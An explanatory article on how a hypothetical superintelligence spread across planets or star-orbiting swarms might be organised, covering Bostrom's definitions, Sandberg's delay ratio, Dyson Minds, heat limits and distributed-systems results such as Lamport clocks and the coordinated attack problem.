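# How a superintelligence spread over long distances or many linked minds could be organised

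## What a distributed superintelligence would be

A distributed superintelligence is a hypothetical system that surpasses human beings in nearly every intellectual field and thinks in many places at once. Those places could be data centres on one planet, computers on two planets, or millions of machines in orbit round a star. Each part works on its own and learns about the others only through signals, which cannot travel faster than light. When the parts are fast and far apart, each can do a great deal of thinking before a signal from the others arrives. Such a system raises the questions of how its builders, or the system itself, might organise it, and at what point its parts would become separate systems.

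### Superintelligence and its forms

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, defined a superintelligence as an intellect that far surpasses the most gifted people in almost everything the mind can do, including original science, sound judgment and dealing with others. He left open whether it would be conscious and what it would run on, and expressly allowed a set of networked computers. But he ruled out companies and the scientific community. He argued that although they can do things no single person can, they are not intellects, and in many fields they do worse than one brain, since nobody can, for example, have a real-time conversation with the scientific community.

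That last remark means that a spread-out system could fail Bostrom's conversation test because of delay, not only because of a lack of intellect. If a visitor asks a swarm of machines around a star a question that needs all of them to answer properly, minutes pass before the far side of the swarm even receives it. The swarm as a whole therefore fails the test, although any single machine in it could chat at once.

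Bostrom's general definition of superintelligence in *Superintelligence* (2014) again compares the system with the best human minds across many general domains. He concedes that the definition is vague, as Wilks (2019) noted in a lecture at Gresham College. Bostrom then distinguishes three forms, which the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 5* summarises. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. The outside world would seem very slow to it, and it might cope by being tiny or living in a virtual world. A quality superintelligence can carry out intellectual tasks that humans in practice cannot, much as humans can do things that other animals cannot. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose joint performance, across many very general domains, vastly outstrips that of any cognitive system of today. Its makers can improve it by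 adding members or organising them better.

Bostrom deliberately includes "today" in the collective definition because he measures collectives against the early twenty-first century. He grants that present-day humanity might look close to superintelligent by the standard of the Pleistocene. He also thinks that any of the three forms could eventually produce the other two, so all three can indirectly achieve the same things even though they differ in what they do well directly.

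A distributed superintelligence is necessarily a collective one, but its members may also be fast, of high quality, or both. *Superintelligence 5* lists the drawbacks of the collective form: the work has to divide into parts that can run in parallel, communication between the parts takes effort, and no single unit is as fast as a comparable speed superintelligence. The guide concludes that a comparable speed superintelligence could do anything a collective one can, at least as well. This holds only if the same computing power can be packed into one fast unit, which isn't possible where energy supply or waste heat forces the machines apart.

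The same guide gives an example of how a collective can be both slow and clever. If someone steals chewing gum from a Target shop, an employee can react as quickly as any other person, but the company as a whole does no new thinking at that moment. It did its thinking months or years earlier, when it set up the procedures and incentives that put the employee there. A system with long delays could work similarly, with slow joint planning and quick local action.

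Organisation also seems to matter a good deal in groups of people. AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* describes a 2010 study by Woolley and colleagues, who gave groups puzzles, brainstorming, moral judgments, negotiations and games of checkers. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on others, and their success had more to do with how well the members coordinated than with their average or highest intelligence. The study tested people on short tasks, so the result is suggestive at best for machines.

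Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) have since set a higher bar in *From AGI to ASI*. They reserve "artificial superintelligence" for a system that outperforms large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks that interest humans. As an illustration, they imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. The system should reliably beat them, in perhaps a tenth of the time or less. The 2010 limit prevents the experts from building a superintelligence themselves. The researchers chose a high bar partly to avoid having to separate individuals from collectives, and on their account one superintelligence may consist of millions of instances acting in parallel.

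Genewein and colleagues, who count large groups of cooperating AI agents among four possible routes to superintelligence, also sketch how societies of such systems might look. In one sketch, huge collectives of fairly similar sub-agents share knowledge continuously, even over large distances, and cooperate to an extreme degree, somewhat like the Borg in *Star Trek*. In another, very diverse specialists and generalists organise themselves through competition, as in a market. Even if the sub-agents in the first sketch shared knowledge continuously, anything sent between planets would arrive minutes late.

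### Nodes, delay and old information

A *node* is a part of the system that can compute and remember on its own, such as a rover on Mars or, in a firm, a branch office with its own staff and files. *Latency*, or delay, is the time a signal takes to travel from one node to another, and the *round trip* is the time there and back.

The space probe Voyager 1, which NASA launched in 1977, is the most distant working machine. In November 2026 it reached one light-day from Earth. Strickland (2025), in *Voyager 1 will reach one light-day from Earth in 2026*, quotes the project manager, Suzy Dodd, as saying that if she sends the probe a "good morning" at eight on a Monday, the response reaches her at about eight on Wednesday.

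*Bandwidth* is the amount of information that a link carries per second, whatever its latency. Voyager's link has low bandwidth and high latency. The Watchers' *Right about now, Voyager 1 is crossing a line* (2026) gives its data rate as about 160 bits a second. At that rate, a page of plain text takes well over a minute to receive, after the signal has travelled for a day. A van full of hard drives has enormous bandwidth but a latency of hours. Sending the contents of a single ten-terabyte drive at one gigabit a second takes most of a day, so people sometimes ship drives by road instead.

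The same trade-off applies at astronomical scale. Curtis, Adams and colleagues (2026), in *The Dyson Minds 2025 Workshop*, compare a radio link with a courier that carries stored data round a black hole. The courier moves more data if its load exceeds the link's data rate multiplied by the time of one orbit. For machines about three light-years from a black hole of ten million solar masses, an orbit takes some 30,000 years and the break-even load is about a zettabyte (a billion terabytes), which they regard as well within what matter can store. A node that can wait 30,000 years may therefore do better with the courier, but urgent messages still have to go by radio or laser.

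More bandwidth does not shorten a message's travel time, so it does not reduce *staleness*, which is how old a piece of information is when a node acts on it. Someone watching a sunset sees the Sun as it was about eight minutes earlier. Mission controllers keep two clocks because of this delay. ESA's *Spacecraft event time vs. Earth receive time* explains them using the Curiosity rover's landing on Mars. One clock shows when something happens at the planet, and the other shows when the news reaches Earth, which was over 13 minutes later that day. Staleness can exceed latency, since a node may leave a message unread or wait for other messages before it acts. It can't be less than the latency if only the distant node has the information.

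The table gives one-way times at the speed of light, about 300,000 kilometres a second. The first three rows are calculated from typical distances. Real links there are slower, because light in glass fibre travels at about two thirds of its speed in a vacuum and every switch adds a delay. For Mars, New Space Economy gives 3 minutes 2 seconds at the closest and 22 minutes 17 seconds at the farthest. NASA puts the range at 4 to 24 minutes, although the distances it states, 35 and 250 million miles, correspond to about 3 and 22 minutes. The figures for swarms come from Curtis and colleagues, and the distance to Proxima Centauri, the nearest star after the Sun, comes from Paul, in *Voyager 1 is almost one light-day from Earth*.

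| Link | Distance | One-way time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Across a chip | 2 cm | 0.07 nanoseconds |
| Across a large data centre | 300 m | 1 microsecond |
| Halfway round the Earth | 20,000 km | 0.07 seconds |
| Earth to Mars | 55 to 400 million km | 3 to 22 minutes |
| Swarm of machines round a Sun-like star | about 180 million km | about 10 minutes |
| Swarm round a supermassive black hole | depends on the orbit | days to years |
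| Sun to the nearest star | 4.2 light-years | 4.2 years |
| Across the galaxy | about 100,000 light-years | about 100,000 years |

The delays grow by a factor of more than 10²² from the top row to the bottom, and a method of coordination that works on one row may be unworkable two rows down. The harm done by a given delay also depends on how fast the nodes think. The researcher Anders Sandberg measures this with a delay ratio, which is the time a signal takes to cross the system divided by the time of one basic processing step.

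### Minds round stars and black holes

The swarms in the table come from the physicist Freeman Dyson, who proposed in 1960 that an advanced civilisation might surround its star with structures that collect all its light. Such a "Dyson sphere" would have to be a swarm of separate satellites, because a solid shell would be unstable. Later writers imagined the swarm as a computer and combined Dyson's idea with one from the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in the 1960s that a machine cleverer than its designers could design a still cleverer one, and so on.

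About 25 astronomers, engineers, computer scientists and philosophers met at MIT on 3 and 4 June 2025 to discuss what they call Dyson Minds. Curtis and colleagues wrote the report, which appeared in April 2026. The participants wanted to know what telescopes might detect, and they concentrated on supermassive black holes because the hot gas that falls into one can outshine any star. They found that they could not predict what a Dyson Mind would look like without some view of how it organises itself. They suggest that latency may matter more than the total power supply in determining whether a Dyson Mind works as one intelligence or as a looser federation of sub-minds.

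They therefore distinguish two kinds of Dyson Mind. In a *coherent* one, the components stay bound together as a single entity. This would take continuity of purpose over tens of thousands of years, because a large swarm has to be built piece by piece. An *incoherent* one resembles an ecosystem. Computing clusters, cultural lineages or competitors occupy the same swarm, share little more than some communication protocols, and sometimes cooperate and sometimes compete. The whole may still show a sort of memory and purpose, as an ant colony or humanity does.

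The line between the two is less sharp than the names suggest. Even the members of a quarrelsome swarm must coordinate their orbits to avoid colliding, and a coherent mind could split off an incoherent part. Curtis and colleagues separate this question from whether the mind was engineered or evolved, and all four combinations are possible.

One view reported from the workshop is that a coherent mind might have no maximum size, provided its architecture can adapt to ever-growing delays. The participants did not test whether an architecture could do this, but they discussed building a simulator to find out. So far they have only arguments and rough calculations.

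### Three meanings of "coherent"

The workshop report uses "coherent" in several senses, which is part of the difficulty. Sometimes the report refers to continuity of purpose, which concerns goals. Elsewhere it requires a mind's internal organisation to stay synchronised with the physics of communication, which has more to do with whether the mind's parts share timely information. It also says that coherent minds might, under certain architectures, reach measurable consciousness, which is a separate issue from the other two.

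Nodes are coherent in the sense of *agreement on facts* when they hold the same picture of the world, or at least the same record of what happened and in what order. They have a *shared goal* when they all act for the same end, even if their pictures of the world differ. *Unity of experience* would mean that a single subject has all of the system's experiences, just as one person both sees the lightning and hears the thunder.

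Voyager 1 and its controllers have the second of these without the first or, on any ordinary view, the third. The probe runs programs that the engineers wrote, and both serve one mission. On 14 November 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *NASA's Voyager 1 Hits Historic One Light-Day Milestone*, the team learned that an antenna in Canberra was picking up the probe's carrier signal but no longer any scientific or engineering data. NASA suspected a fault in an onboard computer and expected the diagnosis to take weeks or longer, because sending a question and getting an answer takes two days. All that time, the probe and the team had the same mission but different information about the probe's state. Old information can still be nearly as good as new when it is about something predictable. The probe's path is predictable, so the engineers knew to the minute when it would pass the light-day mark.

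Minds can also share knowledge without sharing goals, as when two chess players agree on every fact about the board but want opposite results. And minds that share a goal very strongly can still be separate. Shulman, in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, considers software copies of a human brain and argues that evolutionary pressures would favour groups of related copies whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group. Such devotion doesn't require the copies to feel one another's experiences.

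Distance affects agreement, shared goals and unity of experience differently. It directly disrupts agreement, because until a signal arrives, the sender knows something that the receiver does not. A node can have its goal from the start, and needs no further messages about it unless the node changes or somebody wants to revise the goal. Whether delay would break up a single experience depends on what experience is, which philosophers disagree about.

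The strength of the evidence also differs. Claims about agreement have the firmest support. The speed of light is a well-tested law of nature, information theory limits how much a noisy channel can carry, and computer scientists have proved theorems about what nodes can and cannot agree on when messages are late and some nodes fail. Those proofs assume nothing about how intelligent the nodes are, so they apply to a superintelligence wherever their conditions hold. Mathematics also helps to show how nodes that share a goal should act on different information. The evidence on whether separated nodes would *keep* a goal is weaker, because the experiments with people and AI agents involve small systems and short times compared with a swarm that takes tens of thousands of years to build. Claims about a single experience rest on philosophical argument and contested theories of consciousness. The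 idea that anyone would build a mind around a black hole is speculation, since Curtis and colleagues posit, but do not derive, that such a mind would seek out the largest source of energy it could find.

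## Signal delay and the speed of thought

Whether ten minutes is a long delay depends on how much the waiting node could do in that time. A processor that takes a nanosecond (a billionth of a second) per step could complete 600 billion steps. *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects* (Sandberg, 1999) combines the delay and the processing speed in one number, the delay ratio S.

### The delay ratio

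A signal with speed v takes L/v seconds to cross a system of length L. If one basic processing step takes t seconds, the number of steps that fit into the crossing is

S = L / (v × t)

When S is well below 1, a result from the far end arrives before the next step begins, so a designer can treat the system as a single unit. When S is a million, each part takes a million steps before the far end's latest result reaches it.

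| System | Length | Signal speed | Step time | S |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human brain | 0.1 m | 100 m/s | 1 millisecond | 1 |
| Chip | 1 cm | a tenth of light speed | 1 nanosecond | 0.3 |
| Planet-sized computer, fast steps | 12,000 km | light speed | 1 nanosecond | 40 million |
| Planet-sized computer, slow steps | 12,000 km | light speed | 40 milliseconds | 1 |

These values depend a good deal on the inputs. In 1999 Sandberg put S for a microprocessor at 0.001 to 0.01. The value of 0.3 comes from his later essay *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?*, where he assumed slower signals. On that assumption, a chip two centimetres wide that runs at four billion steps a second has an S of nearly 3. His figure for the Internet, about 3, looks too low. He used a length of 1,000 kilometres and steps of a millisecond, but in the same passage he mentions intercontinental delays of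 hundreds of milliseconds, which would put S in the hundreds.

S also doesn't measure how much harm a delay does. As Sandberg points out, a one-minute delay is a problem for a frame of video but not for an e-mail.

### How large a system can be at a given speed

Rearranging the formula gives the largest system that keeps S at 1 or below. In a ball of radius R, the longest straight path is the diameter, so a light signal needs at most 2R/c seconds, where c is the speed of light. If the signal has to arrive within one step, R can be at most tc/2. Needing a reply within the same step doubles the distance, which lowers the limit to tc/4.

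Light travels 30 centimetres in a nanosecond. If a signal must be able to cross the whole system in one step, a system with nanosecond steps can have a radius of at most 15 centimetres, or 7.5 if a reply must arrive in the same step. With femtosecond steps, which are a million times shorter, the maximum radius is about a tenth of a micrometre. A planet-sized system with a radius of 6,000 kilometres can take about 25 steps a second, or half as many with replies. The average delay is still about half the maximum, because two random points in a ball are on average slightly more than one radius apart.

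Because the human mind as a whole acts on a timescale of hundreds of milliseconds, a similar mind could be spread over a large distance without signal delay slowing it down. Sandberg estimates the limit at some 30,000 kilometres for a human-like mind running at normal speed.

The same limit applies to the smallest components, because a transistor has to work as one unit and so must be smaller than the distance a signal covers in one step. A component of radius r can take at most about c/r steps a second, and about 1/r³ such components fit into a unit of volume, so the computing done per unit of volume can grow as 1/r⁴. Halving the radius can therefore give sixteen times as much computing in the same space. But because each component then takes steps twice as fast, a signal takes twice as many steps to cross the machine.

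None of this forbids larger machines. It means that the parts of a larger machine can't all stay in step with one another.

### Zeus and Uranos

Sandberg sketched three enormous computers in an appendix to the 1999 paper. One of them, Zeus, is a ball of diamond-like material with a radius of 9,000 kilometres and 1.8 times the mass of the Earth. Its switches take about a picosecond, so a node acting as one unit can be at most 0.3 millimetres across. A signal between two random points on the surface travels 12,000 kilometres on average. That takes 0.04 seconds, or 40 billion steps, so S is about 4 × 10¹⁰.

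Almost the whole volume of Zeus is wiring. Each node has about 100 links, and one link in a hundred runs to a distant part of the ball. Since two nodes share each link, this comes to half a long link per node. A long link is only a tenth of a micrometre thick, but it is thousands of kilometres long, so half of one takes up 6 × 10⁻⁸ cubic metres, about 2,200 times the volume of the node itself (2.7 × 10⁻¹¹ cubic metres). Sandberg therefore puts the nodes in a surface layer 1,350 metres deep, rather like the cortex of a brain, and fills the interior with connections. Wiring would take up an even larger share of a bigger ball, because the number of nodes grows with the cube of the radius and each long link also gets longer, so the volume of wiring grows with the fourth power.

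Sandberg's own volumes give Zeus about 5 × 10²⁸ nodes, a billion times fewer than the 5 × 10³⁷ he states. This is the ball's volume, 3 × 10²¹ cubic metres, divided by the space that one node needs, including its share of the wiring. The correction lowers the total speed from his figure of up to 10⁴⁹ operations a second to about 5 × 10⁴⁰, but it doesn't affect S, which depends only on distance and step time.

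Even the smaller number is hard to achieve because of heat. Erasing a bit of information always releases heat, and Zeus, which Sandberg keeps at 4 degrees above absolute zero, can radiate only about 10 gigawatts, the output of several large power stations. It can therefore erase at most 2.6 × 10³² bits a second, or one for every 200 million operations on the corrected count. Nearly all of its operations would have to be reversible, meaning that they lose no information and the machine could run them backwards. If all the energy in its signals also became heat, each link could carry only about 70 bits a second within this limit, but Sandberg expects that the machine could recycle most of that energy.

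Uranos is a swarm of separate machines that orbit a Sun-like star at the Earth's distance from the Sun. It uses the same picosecond switches, but the average delay between distant nodes is 660 seconds, so S is about 6.7 × 10¹⁴. But Uranos can use the power of a star and has a huge surface to radiate the heat. It can erase 7.9 × 10⁴⁵ bits a second, about 3 × 10¹³ times as many as Zeus. (Sandberg writes 10²² times, but dividing his two totals gives the smaller figure.) Sandberg's count of 10³⁹ nodes is again too high, since the matter he allows for the swarm would make only a few times 10³³ nodes of the type he uses in Zeus. He suggests combining the designs, with the swarm doing the processing and cold bodies like Zeus orbiting outside it as memory stores.

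The third design, Chronos, packs 5 × 10³⁵ kilograms of quark matter into a 100-kilometre ball and has an S of 3 × 10²⁰. However, Sandberg's own formula implies that this much mass becomes a black hole at any radius below about 740,000 kilometres unless extreme rotation prevents it.

### Delay in large brains

Human brains have Zeus's delay problem on a smaller scale. Sandberg's value of 1 for the human brain assumes fast nerve fibres, but most fibres in the corpus callosum, the bundle that joins the two halves of the brain, are less than a micrometre thick and much slower. In *Time is of the essence*, Ringo and colleagues (1994) estimated that a signal takes over 25 milliseconds to travel one way between the two temporal lobes on a fibre of average size. With Sandberg's step of one millisecond, S between the halves is then about 25. They conjectured that this delay is too long for finely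 detailed, urgent tasks, so one half does the whole task and the halves specialise.

Thicker fibres would carry signals faster, but they take up more space, and the volume of wiring already grows faster than the volume of grey matter as brains get larger, much as it does in Zeus. According to *Distribution of axon diameters in cortical white matter*, an electron-microscope study of three human brains and a macaque's, most fibres are about as thick in large brains as in small ones, and large brains mainly add a few thick, fast fibres.

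Ringo's group tested the idea in a simulated neural network with two halves. They trained a "small brain", with short delays between the halves, and a "large brain", with long delays, to tell patterns apart. When they cut the connections between the halves, the small brain's performance fell faster and further, which suggests that the large brain had learned to rely less on those connections.

Hänggi, Fövenyi and colleagues (2014), in *The hypothesis of neuronal interconnectivity as a function of brain size*, looked for the same pattern in brain scans of 69 women and 69 men. Larger brains had clearly more connections within each half but only slightly more between the halves, and this held within each sex too. That fits the conjecture, but it would also fit a simpler explanation, that long fibres take a lot of resources to grow and a lot of space to house.

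A comparison of 28 species gave weaker support. In *Hemispheric asymmetries and brain size in mammals*, Ocklenburg, El Basbasse and colleagues (2023) reasoned that if delay drives specialisation, species with larger brains should have fewer individuals that use both paws or hands equally. They confirmed two of their six preregistered predictions. Species with larger brains had more right-preferring individuals and fewer left-preferring ones, but the share without a preference didn't change with brain size. Paw preference is only one form of asymmetry, so the study doesn't refute the conjecture, but it suggests that delay is one influence among several. The researchers speculate that social species may benefit when their members favour the same side.

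### Heat and energy push the parts apart

If delay were the only concern, a designer would pack everything into the smallest possible space. Heat makes this difficult. A ball produces heat throughout its volume but can radiate it only from its surface. If it produces P watts per cubic metre and its material can stand a temperature T, the largest workable ball is the one in which the two just balance:

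(4/3)πR³P = 4πR²σT⁴, and so R = 3σT⁴/P

The Stefan–Boltzmann constant, σ, fixes how much heat a surface radiates at a given temperature, and this limits how large a computer can be. In *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?*, Sandberg calculates that at 3,600 kelvin, about the highest temperature molecular matter can survive, a ball of material that uses as much power per unit volume as a modern processor could have a radius of only 29 centimetres. A ball that uses as little power as brain tissue could have a radius of two kilometres. Real machinery would fail well below that temperature. At 600 kelvin, which he took as a cautious limit in 1999, the radius of the brain-like ball shrinks to a metre and a half.

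Running the machine more slowly allows it to be much larger, because on his assumptions the heat falls with the square of the speed. At about 3% of full speed, the machine produces a thousandth of the heat, can be a thousand times as wide, and does about 30 million times as much computing in total. But the region that can stay in step grows only about 32 times as wide, so the machine contains some 30,000 times as many of these regions. A slower, cooler design is therefore more powerful but less unified. Pumping coolant through the interior has a similar trade-off, since the pipes take up room and lengthen the paths between the parts that think.

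Energy supply also forces computers outwards, because they would melt close to a bright source. Curtis and colleagues calculate that a computer orbiting a black hole of a million solar masses that is swallowing gas at full rate must stay about one parsec (3.3 light-years) away to keep near room temperature. The black hole at the centre of our galaxy is so dim that computers could come within about a hundred times the Earth's distance from the Sun. That would cut the delay from the centre from over three years to about 14 hours, but there would be vastly less power to share.

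In Bradbury (1999), *M-Brains trump J-Brains*, a post to a mailing list, Robert Bradbury proposed using all of a star's energy with shells of computers inside one another, a design he named the "Matrioshka brain" after nested Russian dolls. The innermost shell runs on starlight, and each further shell runs, more slowly, on the waste heat of the one inside it. Messages mostly go inwards, where distances are shorter. He called solid planet-sized computers ("Jupiter brains") obsolete, because they would melt if they took in a star's whole output and would waste much of their energy on pumping coolant. He conceded that a compact computer might still be quickest for some problems, and thought the best design would depend on the size of the problem.

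Later calculations removed much of the reason to nest shells. In *Dyson Spheres* (2020), the astronomer Jason Wright found that computing might favour larger, cooler spheres, since erasing a bit takes less energy at low temperatures, but with strongly diminishing returns. Wright then worked out the thermodynamic limits more carefully in *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors* (2023) and found little or no advantage in extra shells. Builders with limited material generally do best with a very small, hot sphere.

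This reduces the conflict between heat and delay but doesn't remove it. Uranos, at the Earth's distance from the Sun, has a temperature of about 395 kelvin. A shell at 1,500 kelvin would have a radius of roughly 10 million kilometres, and a signal would cross it in 70 seconds instead of 17 minutes. With picosecond steps, S would still be about 7 × 10¹³.

### Couriers and beams

A swarm of this sort may still need to move large stores of data between distant parts. By the workshop's rule, a courier is worth sending if it carries more than a beam could transmit during one orbit. A courier on a circular orbit of radius R round a mass M takes 2π√(R³/GM) seconds to go round once, where G is the gravitational constant. In that time a beam with data rate C can send

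I = 2πC√(R³/GM)

In the workshop's example, R is 1 parsec and M is 10⁷ solar masses, so the orbit takes about 9.4 × 10¹¹ seconds. At one gigabit a second, the beam sends about 0.12 zettabytes in that time. Curtis and colleagues give a break-even load of one zettabyte, which would require a link of about 8.5 gigabits a second. Their one-gigahertz channel could reach that rate if the signal were about 360 times as strong as the noise. The break-even load rises in proportion to the data rate, so a link of one terabit a second would raise it to about 120 zettabytes.

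A courier could easily carry a zettabyte of data. The densest molecular memory in Sandberg's review, a theoretical design, holds 5 × 10²¹ bits per cubic centimetre, so a zettabyte would fit in less than two cubic centimetres. Delivering one cubic metre of this memory once per orbit would transfer an average of about five million gigabits per second.

Couriers have to meet the recipients, however, and nodes on that orbit move at about 200 kilometres a second, so a handover between nodes on different paths could be dangerous. Curtis and colleagues also describe the opposite arrangement, in which the data stay in place while the machines move, because each node keeps passing its data to the node behind it in the ring. Data that need to be near one another can then stay close, but the nodes have to transmit constantly.

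### Would fast minds turn inward?

Couriers suit a mind that can wait, but some writers doubt that a very fast mind would wait. Jacob Cannell, for example, argued in 2011 that fast minds would lose interest in distant places and drift apart from one another. His argument has four steps.

Neurons fire at most about a thousand times a second, while electronic circuits switch billions of times a second. A second of human thought therefore takes about a thousand neural steps. An electronic brain that did the same work in a thousand of its own steps would finish in about a millionth of a second, so it would think about a million times faster than a person.

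The speed of light is the same however fast a mind thinks, so a faster mind experiences longer signal delays. To a mind that thinks a million times faster than a human, light appears to travel at 300 metres a second, about the speed of a jet airliner, and a reply from a distant website takes a day or two of subjective time. If the mind is a billion times faster, light appears to travel at 30 centimetres a second and the reply takes years.

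Cannell argues that when news took months to cross a continent, ideas changed within each group faster than they could spread, so languages and cultures split. Modern communication has reversed this. For fast minds, messages would again be slow relative to thought, so cultures would split again, and a world government or even a single market would become unlikely.

Finally, he argues that for every year a probe spends travelling to another star, its builders have a million subjective years in which they could improve their own hardware. The faster they think, the less attractive expansion becomes, so complexity grows inwards.

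Keith Henson, who was active in the early movement for space settlement, reached a similar conclusion in *Transhumanism and the Human Expansion into Space*. He took two subjective seconds as the longest tolerable delay in a conversation. At a speed-up of a million, everyone who wants to talk must then live within about 300 metres of each other. He imagined a ball of that width in the deep sea, where cold water could carry off more than 500 gigawatts of heat from 28 million minds. He spread the minds over the ball's surface, so each further tenfold speed-up would cut the population a hundredfold, leaving 2,800 minds at a speed-up of a hundred million.

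At a speed-up of a million, a reply from the far side of the Earth's orbit would take about 63 subjective years, which is long but within a human lifetime. Henson mistakenly put the delay at 2,169 subjective years, and therefore thought that no society could hold together across that distance.

The second step of Cannell's argument is arithmetic and hard to dispute. His use of history is weaker, because the Roman Empire, which he counts among the societies with slow communication, held together for centuries. Slow news evidently makes unity harder but not impossible. Whether fast minds would think expansion worth the wait depends on their patience, and thinking fast doesn't by itself make a mind impatient. A mind that thinks a million times as fast may also expect to have a million times as many thoughts in its life, in which case the wait takes up no larger share of that life. It could also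 slow down or work on other things in the meantime. And the conclusion that fast minds won't expand has to hold for nearly everybody. Tim Freeman objected in a comment on Henson's article that a community needn't stay organised to spread. If each community founds more than one offshoot that does the same, space still fills up, though with "squabbling fiefdoms".

Sandberg argues more directly in *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?* that a large system can consist of small units that each stay synchronised internally and communicate with one another on slower timescales. The universe might then seem to move at a convenient speed for the civilisation as a whole, even though it seems frozen to individual members.

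The delay ratio shows why this is possible. S for Uranos is enormous only because the step in the formula is a picosecond. If the swarm makes one joint decision an hour, its average delay of 660 seconds gives an S of about 0.2, which is lower than that of the chip in the table. The swarm could make almost 9,000 joint decisions a year, far more than most governments make. The reply therefore refutes the claim that fast parts can't belong to a large, slow whole. It doesn't show whether the parts, which each take some 10¹⁵ steps between joint decisions, would keep following those decisions.

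### Rivals and response time

A mind that is slow as a whole may do well if nobody opposes it. Koichi Takahashi, who works on machine intelligence and computational biology, supposes in *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) that several rival agents control roughly equal amounts of matter and energy. The advantage then goes to whichever agent can predict the others' actions and respond first. A useful prediction has to reach further ahead than the rival's response time and the signal delays on both sides. An agent the size of Uranos has to look at least eleven minutes ahead if it wants to use all its parts, while a compact rival can change its plans in a fraction of a second.

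Financial markets already reward closeness in this way. Henson cites a talk by the technologist Kevin Slavin about trading firms that moved into buildings near Manhattan's main Internet junction because firms further away were behind by eight microseconds, the time light takes to travel 2.4 kilometres.

So rivalry favours compact agents, at least in contests where speed counts. But Takahashi thinks an agent would need an overwhelming lead in speed or foresight to be sure of winning, because many prediction problems become so much harder as they grow that a large increase in computing power improves forecasts only slightly. He also assumes that rivals have equal resources, so his argument may not apply to a spread-out agent with far more energy than its compact rivals.

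The spread-out agent can also station copies of itself wherever something urgent might happen, so that each copy can respond at once to events nearby. Takahashi grants that this helps, but argues that it can't remove the limit, because copies that act on a shared decision must still exchange information and agree, and they can't guarantee to do so within an arbitrarily short time.

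## Reaching agreement without a shared present

Banks and airlines also have to keep copies of their records in agreement across several machines that can only exchange messages, so computer scientists have studied the problem since the 1970s.

### Ordering events without a common clock

The question of what is happening on Mars "now" has no unique answer. According to special relativity, observers who move relative to each other can disagree about which of two distant events came first, if light couldn't have travelled from one to the other. Between Earth and Mars the disagreement stays below a quarter of a second, and engineers can remove it by agreeing on a standard clock. Delay is a bigger problem, because a node can't take an event into account until a message about it arrives.

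*Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System* (Lamport, 1978) therefore orders events by messages instead of by time. One event "happened before" another if it came earlier at the same node, if it was the sending of a message and the other was its receipt, or if a chain of such steps leads from the first to the second. Two events are *concurrent* if no chain links them in either direction, in which case neither can have influenced the other. Relativity orders events in a similar way, but is based on every signal that could pass between them, while Lamport's ordering uses only the messages that nodes actually send.

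Suppose Earth sends message 1 to Mars, and Mars reads it and sends message 2 to a station on the dwarf planet Ceres. Before message 2 arrives, Ceres sends message 3 to Earth, where it arrives after Earth has sent message 1. The sending of message 1 happened before the receipt of message 2, because a chain through Mars links them. But the sending of message 1 and the sending of message 3 are concurrent. Even if a clock showed that Ceres transmitted ten minutes earlier, Earth couldn't have known about it when it sent message 1.

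Lamport's *logical clocks* turn this into numbers. Each node keeps a counter, which it raises at every event and attaches to every message. A node that receives a message sets its counter higher than both its current value and the attached one.

| Event | Counter |
| --- | --- |
| Ceres sends message 3 | 1 |
| Earth sends message 1 | 1 |
| Earth receives message 3 | 2 |
| Mars receives message 1 | 2 |
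| Mars sends message 2 | 3 |
| Ceres receives message 2 | 4 |

The numbers always rise along a chain, but an event with a lower number didn't necessarily happen before one with a higher number. For example, Earth's receipt of message 3 has a lower number than Mars's sending of message 2, yet no chain links them. To put all the events in a single list, the nodes also need a fixed rule for ties, such as alphabetical order by name, which the table uses. The order of concurrent events is then arbitrary, but every node arrives at the same one.

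With such a list, separate nodes can behave like one machine, because nodes that start in the same state and carry out the same commands in the same order end up in the same state. Lamport used this to share a resource that only one node may use at a time. A node that needs the resource sends a numbered request to all the others. It may use the resource once its request is the earliest on its list and every other node has sent it a message with a later number. But each node needs messages from all the others, so the whole system stops if one node stops sending them.

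### What nodes can know about one another

A fact is *common knowledge* when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. In *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, Halpern and Moses (1990) used an older puzzle, the coordinated attack problem, to show why this matters.

Two generals camp on hills on either side of an enemy. They win if they attack together, and a general who attacks alone loses. They have no plan yet and can communicate only by a messenger, who needs an hour for the trip and may be captured. General A sends "attack at dawn", but he won't attack until he knows B received it. B sends a confirmation, but he won't attack until he knows it arrived, and so on.

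No number of confirmations can guarantee a joint attack. Suppose some plan did guarantee one, and take the case in which it needs the fewest delivered messages. That number is at least one, because neither general attacks if no messages are delivered. The sender of the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived. Since the plan guarantees that both generals attack or neither does, the other general has to attack even if that message never reaches him. The plan therefore didn't need the last message, which contradicts the assumption that it used the fewest.

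Each delivered message adds one level of knowledge. First B knows the plan, then A knows that B knows it, and so on. A guaranteed simultaneous attack requires all the levels at once. Halpern and Moses proved more generally that if messages can get lost or take any length of time, communication can't create common knowledge that wouldn't have arisen without it.

Two nodes can reach common knowledge despite a long delay if they both know exactly how long it is. If every message takes exactly ten minutes, the fact that one was sent becomes common knowledge ten minutes later. The difficulty comes from uncertainty about the delay. If a message may arrive either at once or after a second, the sender has to wait a second to be sure that the recipient has it. The recipient doesn't know when the message was sent, so it has to wait another second after receiving it to be sure that the sender knows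 it arrived. Every further level of knowledge takes a further second. A perfect shared clock and a timestamp on each message would solve this problem. Light takes a long but predictable time to travel between planets, so lost messages and imperfect clocks are more of an obstacle to common knowledge than distance is.

Halpern and Moses conclude that, strictly speaking, practical systems can't create common knowledge, because no real clock is perfect. But most joint work needs only something weaker. If a broadcast reaches every node within the same two seconds, the nodes can coordinate actions that start up to two seconds apart. If messages always arrive but the nodes don't know when, they can still coordinate actions that each eventually takes, such as adopting a new file format. Nodes can also tie their knowledge to readings on their own clocks. If Earth tells Mars on Monday to use a new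 code from midnight on Friday, and both know that the message will arrive in time, they can switch together to within the error of their clocks.

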